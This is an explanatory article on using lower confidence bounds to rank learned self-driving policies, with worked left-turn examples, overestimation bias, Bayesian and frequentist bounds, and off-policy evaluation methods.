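# Worst-case confidence value as a safety criterion for learned driving policies

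## How a learned driving policy is scored, and why the score can mislead

A self-driving car's policy is the rule that turns sensor readings into its next action, such as waiting, pulling out, slowing down or changing lane. One way to obtain a policy is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and shifts the policy towards those that earned more reward. When engineers have several candidate policies, they usually keep the one with the highest estimated average reward. But that estimate comes from recorded driving, which includes few or no examples of unusual situations.

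The worst-case confidence value, which statisticians call a lower confidence bound, is a more cautious score. A policy's true average reward exceeds it with a stated probability, given the data collected so far. Its name comes from *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), a *Nature Machine Intelligence* article from a group led by Tsinghua University. The article's author statement credits Zhong Cao and Weitao Zhou with a technique for continuous improvement "using the worst confidence value". The idea predates the article. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) lists work from 2020 onwards that maximises a conservative lower bound instead of an average.

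### A left turn as a Markov decision process

Take an unprotected left turn, where the car has to cross oncoming traffic and no green arrow holds that traffic back. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases*, set up such a turn in CARLA, an open driving simulator, and described it as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form for a chain of decisions with uncertain results. Its parts are these:

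- The **state** $s$ holds the position, orientation and velocity of the car and of the four nearest road users. If fewer than four are around, stationary placeholders far away fill the empty slots, because the neural network needs an input of fixed length.
- The **action** $a$ is one of ten manoeuvres, selected afresh every tenth of a second. Nine are smooth curves with different sideways offsets and target speeds. The tenth is braking to a stop as soon as possible.
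- The **reward** $r$ is a score for each step. Jerky motion, drifting from the reference path and departing from the target speed of 30 km/h all cost points. A collision costs 500.
- The **transition** $T$ gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and action. Everything the other drivers might do is in here.
- The **discount factor** $\gamma$, a number above 0 and at most 1, shrinks rewards that lie further in the future, and the **horizon** $H$ is the number of steps ahead that count.

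The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Real traffic breaks this assumption because the state lists positions and speeds but not drivers' intentions. Hoel's doctoral thesis, *Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving using Reinforcement Learning* (2021), describes the common workaround of treating the current observation, or a short run of recent ones, as if it were the full state.

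With these parts in place, the expected cumulative reward of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$, or its value for short, is

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

In words: start the turn from the same situation endlessly many times, follow the policy each time, add up the discounted rewards of each attempt, and take the average. The usual rule then picks the policy with the highest value,

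$$\pi^*(s) = \underset{\pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; V_\pi(s).$$

What a value means depends on how the reward is defined. A second left-turn study, *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023), is set at a T-junction. It gives 1 point for completing the turn and 0 for colliding or getting stuck, with a discount factor of 0.995. The value is then the chance of completing the turn, reduced according to the time taken. (At ten steps a second, a success six seconds away counts for about 74 percent of an immediate one.) A policy that always crashes and one that never moves both score zero, so the value alone does not separate a dangerous policy from a useless one, though the 500-point penalty in the other study does.

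Nobody can compute a policy's true value on real roads, because it is an average over the possible behaviour of other drivers, and nobody knows how likely each behaviour is. Engineers estimate it from recorded drives. Some train a neural network to output values directly, while others learn a model of traffic and simulate drives in it.

An example with invented figures shows how sensitive the estimate can be to rare collisions. Suppose that going now loses 20 points if all goes well, that waiting for the next gap loses 30 and never ends in a collision, and that a collision loses a further 500. Without discounting, going is the better choice as long as it leads to a collision less than 2 percent of the time. If the true risk is 3 percent, going scores −35 on average, so waiting is better. But 20 recorded attempts at this turn would contain no collision more than half the time ($0.97^{20} \approx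 0.54$), and the recorded average for going would then be −20, which makes it look ten points better than waiting.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

An oncoming car with no indicator on may go straight or turn off. A million recordings of the same approach would show how often drivers do each, but not what this driver will do. This is aleatoric uncertainty, randomness in the traffic itself, which more data does not reduce. The value formula already accounts for it because the expectation averages over everything that might happen.

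Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data, and more data reduces it. Hoel gives the example of an agent trained on normal driving that then encounters an accident or a speeding driver. On a simulated highway, he trained agents among traffic moving at 15 to 35 metres per second, then put a stationary car in the lane ahead, with other vehicles blocking a lane change. A standard deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action, braked too late to avoid a crash. A second agent, which estimated its epistemic uncertainty and braked fully when the estimate was high, stopped in time. This was a single illustrative scene, but Hoel found the same pattern over many test drives at a simulated intersection. When he set no limit on the permitted uncertainty, collisions rose markedly as he increased the speed of crossing traffic beyond the 15 metres per second used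 in training.

The distinction matters for scoring because the formula does not include epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the expectation itself. A single estimated value does not show how uncertain the estimate is, so a rule that picks the highest value treats an estimate of −20 from 20 drives the same as an estimate of −20 from 20,000 drives.

The division between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on how the state is defined. If the car's cameras can detect indicator lights, some of the oncoming driver's behavior that looked random can be learned from data.

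### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Estimation errors would do less harm if they cancelled out. Picking the maximum stops them from cancelling. A manoeuvre can come out on top because it is good or because its estimate happens to be too high, so the winners include more overestimates than underestimates. In symbols, for noisy estimates $\hat{Q}_a$ of the value of each action $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \hat{Q}_a\right] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{Q}_a\right].$$

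The left side is the value the planner predicts it will get, on average. If each estimate is correct on average, the right side is the best value actually available.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) gives a lower bound on this effect. If all $m$ actions in a state have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero with a mean squared error of $C$, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. For ten manoeuvres, as in the left turn, that is a third of the root-mean-square error. The typical excess is larger. If the errors are independent and uniformly distributed between -20 and +20 points, the highest estimate among ten equally good manoeuvres is too high by $20 \times 9/11$, or about 16 points, on average. Any source of error can cause this, even when the method is unbiased and the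 sensors are good.

The bias is worst when the available manoeuvres are about equally good. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports simulations in which it falls sharply once one action is clearly better than the rest, because noise then doesn't change which action scores highest. When a lorry fills the only gap, for example, "brake" is so much better than "go" that the bias doesn't affect their ranking.

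Learning can compound the error. In Q-learning, a widely used method, the training target for an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted *maximum* of the estimated values in the next state, so an overestimate at one moment feeds into the estimates for earlier moments. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) isolates this effect in an experiment with artificial noise. Although the noise averaged zero, Q-learning settled on values above the optimal ones. SARSA, which averages over the policy's next actions instead of taking a maximum, was barely affected.

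Overestimating every value by the same amount would do no harm, as van Hasselt and colleagues point out, because the ranking of actions would stay the same. In practice the errors are uneven and tend to be largest where data are thin. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed this by fitting curves to exact, noise-free values at a handful of sampled states. A more flexible curve passed through every sample but was further from the true values in between, which made the overestimation worse. Neural networks are also very flexible, so they can make the same kind of error. In the same paper's Atari experiments, a deep Q-network's scores fell during training when its overestimation began.

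Double DQN reduces the overestimation of action values by using one network to select the action and another to evaluate it. This helped a good deal on Atari, but *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the mitigation as partial because one network is an older copy of the other, so the two are not fully separate.

The same thing happens when the choice is between whole policies. Bastani and colleagues call it the winner's curse and demonstrate it with the assignment of refugees to cities. They simulated a setting in which no assignment policy could beat random assignment, then used a standard method that learns a model of outcomes and scores the chosen policy with it. The method estimated employment gains of around 60 percent, when the true gain was zero. Using separate data to choose the policy and to score it does not reliably fix this, because both sets of data can lead to the same systematic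 error in the model. One cause they identify is regularisation, a standard technique for keeping a model from fitting noise, which pulls estimates towards zero where data are scarce. If the only large number in a driving reward is a 500-point penalty, this pull would make unfamiliar manoeuvres look safer than they are. This is an inference, since they did not study cars, but a planner that scores manoeuvres inside a learned traffic model could have the same problem.

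### Long-tail cases, and why more data may not help

Long-tail cases are rare driving situations with little or no recorded data. *Dash2Sim* (2026), which presents a method for turning dashcam videos into driving simulations, lists debris and animals on the road, washed-out lane markings, vehicles on the wrong side, snow and fog. Work zones often combine several rare conditions, such as cones, a lane closure that contradicts the map and a worker directing traffic by hand. Rare situations are not necessarily dangerous. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces a dataset that defines the tail partly by frequency alone, so it also includes night driving and ordinary lane changes. The reliability of a value estimate depends on how many comparable drives the data contain.

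Collecting more data fills this gap slowly. Within a given area of operation, each further hour of fleet driving is mostly common scenarios, so rare events take more and more driving to collect. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has logs spanning millions of miles, and according to *WOD-E2E* (2025) the vast majority of them show ordinary driving. Waymo's researchers had to build a search procedure to extract the rare scenes.

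More data can also make a policy worse in a rare case. Suppose the car correctly waits at an awkward junction, and the training data gains three new recordings in which a car took a tight gap and happened to get through safely. The estimated value of going then rises above that of waiting, and the policy switches to going. This can happen even without new recordings of the junction. One neural network produces the values for every situation, so training on many ordinary turns also shifts its values for unusual ones, and nothing in the data corrects the shift. Cao and colleagues start from the observation that training on more data does not always improve performance, which they call a safety concern.

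An overall success rate is a poor way to detect such changes. If a type of situation makes up one turn in 10,000, a fall in its success rate from 90 to 60 percent would lower the overall rate by 0.003 percentage points, which a slight improvement in ordinary turns would hide.

Zhou and colleagues tested how the usual rule, always taking the manoeuvre with the highest expected value, performs when training data are uneven. In CARLA, they generated 300 versions of the left turn and made training data plentiful for some, scarce for others and absent for the rest. A planner following the rule avoided collisions in every test drive of the typical cases and in 93.97 percent of drives in the long-tail cases. This gap probably overstates the effect of missing data, because they sorted the cases using their own lower-bound estimate, which is low when data are scarce but also when a turn is hard.

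In their T-junction study, Zhou and colleagues compared a learned policy with a conventional rule-based planner throughout training. The learned policy did worse until about 120,000 training steps, which shows how long the unreliable period can last even for a single location. They expect real roads to require far more data.

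## What the worst-case confidence value says and how it ranks policies

The worst-case confidence value allows for thin data: the fewer drives support an estimated average, the further the value lies below it.

### The definition and the ranking rule

Zhou and colleagues define the bound in their left-turn paper by a condition it has to meet. Write $\tilde V_\pi(s)$ for the true expected cumulative reward of candidate policy $\pi$ from situation $s$, $D$ for the data collected so far, and $V^L_\pi(s, D)$ for the bound. For every candidate policy,

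$$P\left(\tilde V_\pi(s) \ge V^L_\pi(s, D) \,\middle|\, D\right) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Engineers choose $\delta$, the tolerated probability that the true value lies below the bound. With $\delta = 0.05$ the confidence level is 95 percent. (The paper has $Q$ in place of $V$, since it scores each policy by the manoeuvre it starts with. It also uses the bound with its sign reversed, under the name "long-tail" rate, though some passages give that name to the bound itself.)

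The condition alone does not determine a single number, because minus a million would meet it for any left turn. The useful bound is the highest number that meets it. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2019) builds this into the objective by choosing the policy and the guaranteed return together, so that the guarantee is as high as the condition allows. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces this "percentile criterion" to work by Delage and Mannor in 2010. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) similarly puts a lower bound on a robot's success rate from a small number of trials, and looks for the bound that underestimates the true rate by as little as possible, whatever that rate is.

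The ranking rule is then short:

$$\pi_L(s) = \underset{\pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; V^L_\pi(s, D).$$

The usual rule has the estimated average in place of $V^L$. The candidates, the reward and the data can all stay the same.

The bound's absolute value is also useful. Behzadian and colleagues point out that if even the best candidate has a poor guarantee, the people responsible can collect more data or try another method before deploying anything. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) likewise uses a high-confidence lower bound to judge a candidate driving policy from data that the current policy generated. In that paper, $\delta$ is the confidence itself, so 0.95 there corresponds to 0.05 here.

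### Twenty clean turns against 3,000 clean waits

In the left-turn example, now with new invented figures, the total return is 10 for turning at once, 6 for waiting for a longer gap, and −500 for any attempt that ends in a collision. The data contain 20 immediate turns and 3,000 waits, all without a collision. The estimated average returns are therefore 10 and 6, so the car turns at once under the usual rule.

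The bounds depend on how high the collision risk could be, given these clean records. If every attempt has the same collision probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ clean attempts in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Pilot studies of new drugs raise the same problem when none of a handful of patients has a side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the upper limit by setting that chance equal to $\delta$ and solving for the probability:

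$$(1-p_u)^n = \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_u = 1 - \delta^{1/n}.$$

At 95 percent confidence, the limit is 13.9 percent for the 20 immediate turns and 0.1 percent for the 3,000 waits. Putting these limits into the average return gives the two lower bounds:

$$\text{turn at once:}\quad 10\,(1-0.1391) - 500 \times 0.1391 \approx -60.9$$

$$\text{wait:}\quad 6\,(1-0.000998) - 500 \times 0.000998 \approx 5.5$$

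Waiting ranks well above turning immediately under the bound. All 20 immediate turns were completed without a collision, but a run like that would still happen about 5 percent of the time at a junction where one attempt in seven ends in a collision. Carter and Woolson similarly warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because a few patients came through unhurt.

Further clean turns raise the bound quickly. The table keeps the record for waiting at 3,000.

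| Collision-free immediate turns | Upper limit on collision risk | Lower bound for turning at once | Choice by highest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | −60.9 | wait |
| 100 | 3.0% | −5.1 | wait |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.4 | wait |
| 338 | 0.9% | 5.5 | turn at once |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 8.5 | turn at once |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5 | turn at once |

The ranking flips at 338 turns, where the bound for turning at once first exceeds the bound for waiting. This figure depends on the confidence level and collision penalty that engineers choose. At 99 percent confidence, the ranking flips at 490 turns. If a collision meant a return of −5,000 instead of −500, it would flip at 1,667. That is about five times as many turns, not ten, because the heavier penalty also lowers the bound for waiting to 1. If one of the immediate turns had ended in a collision, the ranking would flip at 536 turns under the general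 version of Carter and Woolson's limit.

### The worst traffic model, not the worst crash

The phrase "worst case" is easy to misread. Zhou and colleagues start from a set $\mathcal{T}$ of traffic models that has at least a $1-\delta$ probability of containing the true one. They estimate the policy's average return under each model in the set and keep the lowest:

$$V^L_\pi(s, D) = \min_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \hat V_\pi(s, T).$$

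In the left-turn example, a traffic model is just a collision probability. For turning at once, the set of models runs from 0 to 13.9 percent, and the worst is 13.9 percent. Even under that model, about six turns in seven succeed, so the bound is −60.9 rather than −500.

A planner that scored manoeuvres by their worst possible outcome could not rank turning against waiting, because it would give both −500. No number of collision-free drives rules out a collision. The same happens at $\delta = 0$, which Behzadian and colleagues identify with the true worst case, because the set must then include a model in which every attempt crashes. They describe a small positive value such as 0.05 as the common choice, which gives a meaningful guarantee without too much caution. At $\delta = 0.5$, the criterion maximises the median return.

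Because the bound is on an average, it does not rule out actions with a well-documented collision risk. If the data contained a million immediate turns and one in 200 had ended in a collision, the bound for turning immediately would be about 7.4, and the planner would turn.

*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) restates the criterion as a value at risk, a term from finance for a low percentile. Here it is a low percentile of the policy's *average* return across the plausible traffic models, so it reflects epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is correct. In finance and in much of reinforcement learning, value at risk and the related conditional value at risk describe the spread of individual outcomes, which is aleatoric uncertainty.

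They also show that taking the minimum over a set of models can produce more caution than the definition requires. Their example has one decision with three possible results. Two of them earn 0.25, the third costs 1, and the data suggest that the costly one happens about 5 percent of the time. A standard method collects all models within a fixed distance of the average one, making the distance just large enough for 80 percent confidence. The set it produces includes a model in which the costly result has an 18 percent chance, and the guaranteed return under that model is 0.025. Lobo and colleagues put the highest guarantee that the definition allows at 0.17. (Calculating it directly from the distribution they state gives 0.15, which is still six times as high.)

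The shortfall comes from how the method measures distance. It includes differences in the probabilities of all three results, so the set must be large enough to cover uncertainty about how often each of the two harmless results occurs, even though both earn the same reward. A traffic model has far more than three possible next states, and most of the differences between them don't affect whether the car crosses safely. Lobo and colleagues prove that sets of this kind can grow considerably with the number of states, so a planner that uses one may wait at junctions where the data already justify going.

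### Two readings of "95 percent"

The definition is Bayesian because it gives a probability *given the data*. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a distribution over the possible collision probabilities, and updates it with the recorded drives. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* (Möller and Ahrenfeldt, 2021) explains the update for medical trials in which one group has no events. If the prior is a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then after $d$ events and $h$ non-events the updated distribution is beta with parameters $\alpha + d$ and $\beta + h$.

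Under a uniform prior ($\alpha = \beta = 1$), all collision probabilities are equally likely beforehand. After 20 clean turns, this prior gives an upper limit of 13.3 percent and a lower bound of −57.8, close to the −60.9 above. Jeffreys' prior ($\alpha = \beta = 0.5$), another common default, puts more weight on very small and very large probabilities and gives a limit of about 9 percent and a bound of about −36. The planner waits under both priors, but the bound differs by more than 20 points on the same data. Möller and Ahrenfeldt also found that the choice of method mattered in small samples and much less in large ones.

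The Bayesian calculation also shows that the usual rule goes wrong here partly because of how it estimates the average. After 20 turns without a collision, the rule estimates the risk as exactly zero. With a uniform prior, the average risk is 1 in 22, which makes the expected return of turning at once −13.2. A planner that maximised expected reward while averaging over this uncertainty would therefore also wait. It would start turning after 121 clean turns, whereas the Bayesian lower bound requires 337. The lower bound is more cautious than a careful average, but by much less than a comparison of −60.9 with 10 suggests.

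On the frequentist reading, the true collision probability is a fixed number, and the 95 percent describes the procedure. If engineers collected many datasets at the same junction and computed a bound from each, at least 95 percent of the bounds would be correct. Suppose immediate turns at a junction have a true collision risk of 14 percent, which gives them a true value of −61.4. About 4.9 percent of datasets with 20 turns would contain no collision, and each of those would give a bound of −60.9, which is slightly too high. The other datasets would give lower bounds that hold, so the procedure meets the 95 percent guarantee at this junction even though it is wrong for every dataset without a collision. It does not give the probability that the bound from one particular dataset is correct.

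Frequentist bounds need no prior, which is an advantage when nobody can defend one. But according to Behzadian and colleagues, these bounds may need an excessive amount of data. In one of their tests, where a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, the best Bayesian guarantee at 95 percent confidence was 12 percent below the return predicted by the average model, while the best frequentist guarantee was 69 percent below it. Zhou and colleagues write their definition in the Bayesian form but state no prior, and they approximate the set of plausible models by resampling the data.

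The choice of reading also matters when the planner picks the highest of several bounds, because a weaker form of the winner's curse returns on the frequentist reading. If each of ten bounds has a 5 percent chance of being too high, the chance that at least one is too high could reach 50 percent, and the highest bound is more likely than the others to be too high. One remedy is to divide the tolerance among the candidates, at 0.5 percent each, but this lowers the bound for turning at once from −60.9 to −108.7.

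Using the same set of traffic models for every candidate avoids the division. If the set contains the true model, the minimum over it is a valid lower bound for every candidate at once, including the one the planner picks. The Bayesian reading also avoids the problem if the prior is right, because the probability already takes into account the data that determined the choice.

### What caution costs

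If turning at once was safe all along, each needless wait loses 4 points. A thousand of them lose 4,000 points, about as many as eight collisions. The reward function makes one collision equivalent to roughly 128 needless waits. Anyone who finds that ratio too low has to change the collision penalty, because the confidence level only governs how much evidence the planner requires.

The car may also wait indefinitely. If it always follows the highest bound, it never turns at once, so the count stays at 20 and the ranking never flips. The other 318 turns have to come from another source, such as human drivers or a different policy. A planner with a learned traffic model is better placed because it can learn something about what would happen if it went by watching traffic while it waits. This relies on the assumption by Zhou and colleagues that the movements of surrounding vehicles do not depend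 on the car's own action. The assumption is weakest for the turn itself, where it matters most, since an oncoming driver may well brake for a car that pulls out. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that planning for the worst model can produce deadlocks in which the car does not move at all, and they accept this in long-tail cases because no faster policy has a guarantee there.

A planner can lose far more points by being overconfident than by being too cautious. Waiting needlessly loses at most 4 points. If the true collision risk of turning at once is 3 percent, turning has a value of −5.3, and a planner that prefers it to a safe wait loses 11.3 points per turn. At a risk of 14 percent, it loses 67.

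A short argument shows how much the cautious rule can lose in general. Let $\pi^*$ be the candidate with the highest true value and $\pi_L$ the one with the highest bound, and assume that the bounds hold. Then

$$\tilde V_{\pi_L} \;\ge\; V^L_{\pi_L} \;\ge\; V^L_{\pi^*}.$$

The left inequality holds because a bound lies below the true value, and the right one holds because $\pi_L$ has the highest bound. The loss from choosing $\pi_L$ instead of $\pi^*$ is therefore at most $\tilde V_{\pi^*} - V^L_{\pi^*}$, the gap between the best candidate's true value and its bound. Having little data about bad candidates does no harm, because it only lowers their bounds. Under the usual rule, a single badly overestimated candidate can cause a large loss.

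For a safe immediate turn, this distance is 70.9 points after 20 turns and 1.5 points after 1,000. If no collisions occur, it shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of turns. The two rules choose the same manoeuvre once the distance is small enough relative to the 4-point advantage of turning at once, which happens after 338 immediate turns. More data about waiting delays this agreement only a little. If the car went on waiting forever without a collision, the bound for waiting would approach 6 and the rules would agree after 381 immediate turns. Candidates whose true values are closer together need more data to separate, but choosing the wrong one loses fewer points.

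### An earlier algorithm: cautious generalisation

The idea of maximising a lower bound computed from a fixed dataset predates its use in driving. In *Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (an extended version of a 2010 conference paper), Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues look for the sequence of actions with the highest return in the least favourable environment that fits the data. They assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that there are known limits on how abruptly the environment can change between nearby states. They consider only environments that reproduce every recorded step and respect those limits.

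Finding the least favourable environment exactly is hard, so their algorithm, CGRL (for "cautious generalization"), computes a somewhat lower number that is easier to obtain. It joins recorded steps into an artificial drive and charges a penalty wherever they do not meet. If the step used at time $t$ starts in state $x_t$, earns $r_t$ and ends in state $y_t$, the bound for a drive of $T$ steps is

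$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big[r_t - L_{T-t}\,\lVert y_{t-1} - x_t\rVert\Big], \qquad L_N = L_\rho\left(1 + L_f + \dots + L_f^{\,N-1}\right),$$

where $y_{-1}$ is the actual starting state. The constant $L_\rho$ limits how fast the reward changes with distance, and $L_f$ limits how far two nearby states can drift apart in one step. The algorithm then searches for the chain of recorded steps with the highest $B$ and returns the actions in that chain. The work grows with the square of the number of recorded steps.

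In an invented example, $L_\rho = 2$, $L_f = 1$, and three recorded steps are joined with a half-metre mismatch at each join, including the one at the start. The penalties are 3, 2 and 1, so the bound is 6 points below the sum of the recorded rewards. On a ten-step drive, the first mismatch lowers the bound by 20 points per metre. If $L_f$ is 1.5, so that small differences can grow by half at every step, that figure rises to about 227. Fonteneau and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, the guarantee can become very weak over long horizons unless the recorded steps nearly meet.

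One test of CGRL used a robot that has to reach a rewarding area on the far side of a puddle, where standing in the puddle is heavily penalised. When the data covered the whole plane, CGRL and a standard method, fitted Q iteration, both led the robot around the puddle. All the recorded steps with large penalties were then deleted, which left data much like a junction's records with no collisions. Fitted Q iteration now sent the robot straight through the puddle, because it filled the gap with the harmless rewards recorded nearby, while CGRL still led it around. This is only one example, and the return that CGRL guaranteed was rather conservative even with the full data.

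Fonteneau and colleagues also prove a version of the agreement seen in the left turn. The distance between the bound and the true return is at most a constant times the radius of the largest gap in the data. Once that distance is smaller than the difference in return between the best action sequence and the next best, CGRL is certain to choose an optimal sequence.

Their guarantee has no $\delta$ because it holds with certainty if the two constants are right. It does not hold if they are too small. It also does not apply to real traffic as it stands, because it assumes a deterministic environment. If two recorded drives begin in the same state with the same action and an oncoming driver yields in only one of them, no deterministic environment fits both.

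## Computing the bound from recorded drives

Each of the 20 clean turns could end in only two ways, so the collision probability was the only unknown in calculating the lower bound of −60.9. Real drives can have many different returns, depending on delays, jerks and braking. General statistical formulas can bound the value in this case using little more than a list of returns. They are simplest to apply when the candidate policy itself drove the recorded cars.

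### When the candidate did the driving

Suppose a candidate has completed $n$ independent drives from comparable situations. Their returns have the average $\bar G$ and the standard deviation $s$. The normal approximation to the lower bound is

$$\bar G - z\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where $z$ is 1.645 for 95 percent confidence. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent returns varies from dataset to dataset roughly along a bell curve. The fraction $s/\sqrt n$ estimates the width of that curve.

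Hoeffding's inequality makes no assumption about the shape of any curve. It needs only a lowest and a highest possible return, $G_{\min}$ and $G_{\max}$:

$$\bar G - (G_{\max}-G_{\min})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

All 20 immediate turns returned 10, so their standard deviation is zero and the normal approximation gives a bound of 10. Hoeffding's inequality subtracts 0.274 times the 510-point range from the mean, which gives a bound of −129.6.

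The bound of 10 understates the uncertainty, because the normal approximation estimates it from the spread of the recorded returns, and a collision that has not happened yet adds nothing to that spread. If the true collision risk is 3 percent, turning at once is worth −5.3, but 54 percent of datasets with 20 turns contain no collision and give a bound of 10. The bound therefore fails at least 54 percent of the time, when it should fail 5 percent of the time. With 100 turns it still fails almost one time in five, because even a dataset with one collision gives a bound of −3.5, which is above the true value. The central limit theorem still holds, but the rarer collisions are, the more drives the normal approximation needs to be accurate. The bootstrap has the same weakness, because it resamples the recorded returns and so never produces a collision if the dataset contains none.

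Hoeffding's bound is loose because it has to hold for every distribution of returns between −500 and 10, including one in which half the drives crash and the average of 20 drives varies widely. The formula does not account for the recorded returns being identical. The bound's margin also shrinks only with the square root of the number of drives, so reducing it to one point would take about 390,000 clean turns, compared with about 1,500 using the exact limit on the collision risk.

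The empirical Bernstein inequality is a compromise that uses both the spread and the range:

$$\bar G - s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7\,(G_{\max}-G_{\min})\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The last term shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ but remains when the spread is zero, so a clean record still leaves some uncertainty. This bound is looser than Hoeffding's for 20 turns but much tighter for 3,000 waits.

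| Method, at 95 percent confidence | 20 clean immediate turns | 3,000 clean waits | Clean immediate turns needed to outrank waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Hoeffding | −129.6 | −5.3 | 1,663 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −221.0 | 4.5 | 807 |
| Exact limit on collision risk | −60.9 | 5.5 | 338 |

An earlier paper from the Tsinghua group, *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2021), evaluated confidence in a learned policy with the Lindeberg–Lévy theorem. This is the standard central limit theorem for independent returns with the same distribution, and it underlies the normal approximation. In their T-junction study, Zhou and colleagues attribute the same approach to a 2022 follow-up, *Trustworthy safety improvement for autonomous driving using reinforcement learning*, but that is second-hand evidence. The theorem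 alone does not determine how either system treats a handful of identical returns.

Zhou and colleagues used the bootstrap and separately required a minimum number of training updates for the manoeuvre in similar situations. This requirement can catch cases where there are few data but they happen to agree. However, it counts updates rather than recorded steps, and they note that training can reuse a single step many times.

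### When another policy did the driving

Most candidates have never driven on a road. The recordings come from people, older software or a rule-based baseline. Estimating a candidate's value from them is off-policy evaluation, and its classic tool is importance sampling, which gives more weight to the drives that the candidate would have been more likely to produce:

1. At each step of a recorded drive, divide the probability that the candidate would choose the recorded manoeuvre by the probability that the recording policy would choose it.
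2. Multiply these ratios over the whole drive to get the drive's weight.
3. Multiply the drive's return by its weight.
4. Average the results over all recorded drives.

In symbols, for a candidate $\pi$, a recording policy $\pi_b$ and a drive $h$ with return $G(h)$,

$$w(h)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat V_\pi=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(h_i)\,G(h_i).$$

The formula contains no traffic model because the probabilities of traffic's responses cancel in the ratio. The probability of a whole drive depends on the policy's choices and on how traffic responds to them, but given the same state and action, traffic responds with the same probabilities whichever policy is driving.

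Suppose the recording policy turned at once in 10 percent of attempts and waited in the rest, while the candidate would do each half the time. An immediate turn then has a weight of 5 and a wait has a weight of about 0.56. If the data contain 20 clean turns and 180 clean waits, the weighted average is 8, halfway between 10 and 6, as it should be. But the weights add no information about collisions, so the estimate still relies on the same 20 turns.

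Importance sampling also requires the recording policy's action probabilities, which nobody knows for a human driver, and that policy must sometimes have done what the candidate would do. If it never did, part of the candidate's average is missing. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) rescales all returns to lie between 0 and 1, so a missing part can only make the estimate too low. If driving penalties were left as negative returns, a missing part would make the estimate too high. For example, a candidate that always chose unrecorded manoeuvres would give every recorded drive a weight of zero and so score 0, which is higher than the score of any drive that lost points.

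### Why the weights explode

At ten decisions a second, the weight for a ten-second drive is the product of 100 ratios. If the candidate is 10 percent more likely than the recording policy to choose each recorded manoeuvre, the weight is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. If it is 10 percent less likely each time, the weight is about 0.00003.

Real drives mix ratios above and below 1. Suppose the recording policy picks between two manoeuvres with equal probability at every step, and the candidate picks them with probabilities of 75 and 25 percent. The ratios are 1.5 and 0.5. The average weight over all possible drives is exactly 1, but a typical 100-step drive has 50 of each ratio and a weight of about 0.0000006. Extremely rare drives with enormous weights raise the average to 1, and almost no realistic dataset contains them. The estimate is therefore usually far too low and, very rarely, far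 too high.

When the policies differ less, it takes longer drives for the problem to become severe. If the candidate's probabilities are 55 and 45 percent, then by a common rule of thumb 100 recorded ten-second drives are worth about 37 drives by the candidate itself. If the drives last a minute, 100 recordings are worth less than one drive by the candidate.

Hoeffding's inequality is useless here because, even with the 55–45 candidate, a single weighted return can reach 13,800, while true values lie between 0 and 1. Getting a margin of 0.1 would take about 28 billion drives.

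### High-confidence off-policy evaluation

High-confidence off-policy evaluation uses data from one policy to compute a lower confidence bound on the value of another. Thomas and colleagues compare three ways to do it.

One method uses a concentration inequality, a variant of the empirical Bernstein bound that reduces every weighted return above a threshold $c$ to $c$. This can only lower the average, so the lower bound stays valid, and the margin depends on $c$ instead of the largest possible weight. Lowering $c$ narrows the margin but can also lower the average, so Thomas and colleagues use a twentieth of the data to choose $c$ and the rest to compute the bound.

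Thomas and colleagues also try Student's t-test, a version of the normal approximation for small samples, and a bootstrap with 2,000 resamples and a correction for skewed data. Both usually give tighter bounds but rely on assumptions that may be false. The researchers call the resulting algorithms "semi-safe".

The error rates were checked by computing 95 percent bounds on the mean of a distribution with a long tail of high values, like that of weighted returns. The samples ranged from 20 to 2,000 values, with 100,000 trials. The concentration inequality never gave a bound above the true mean. The t-test did so less often than the permitted 5 percent in small samples and approached 5 percent in large ones, while the bootstrap stayed near 5 percent at all sample sizes.

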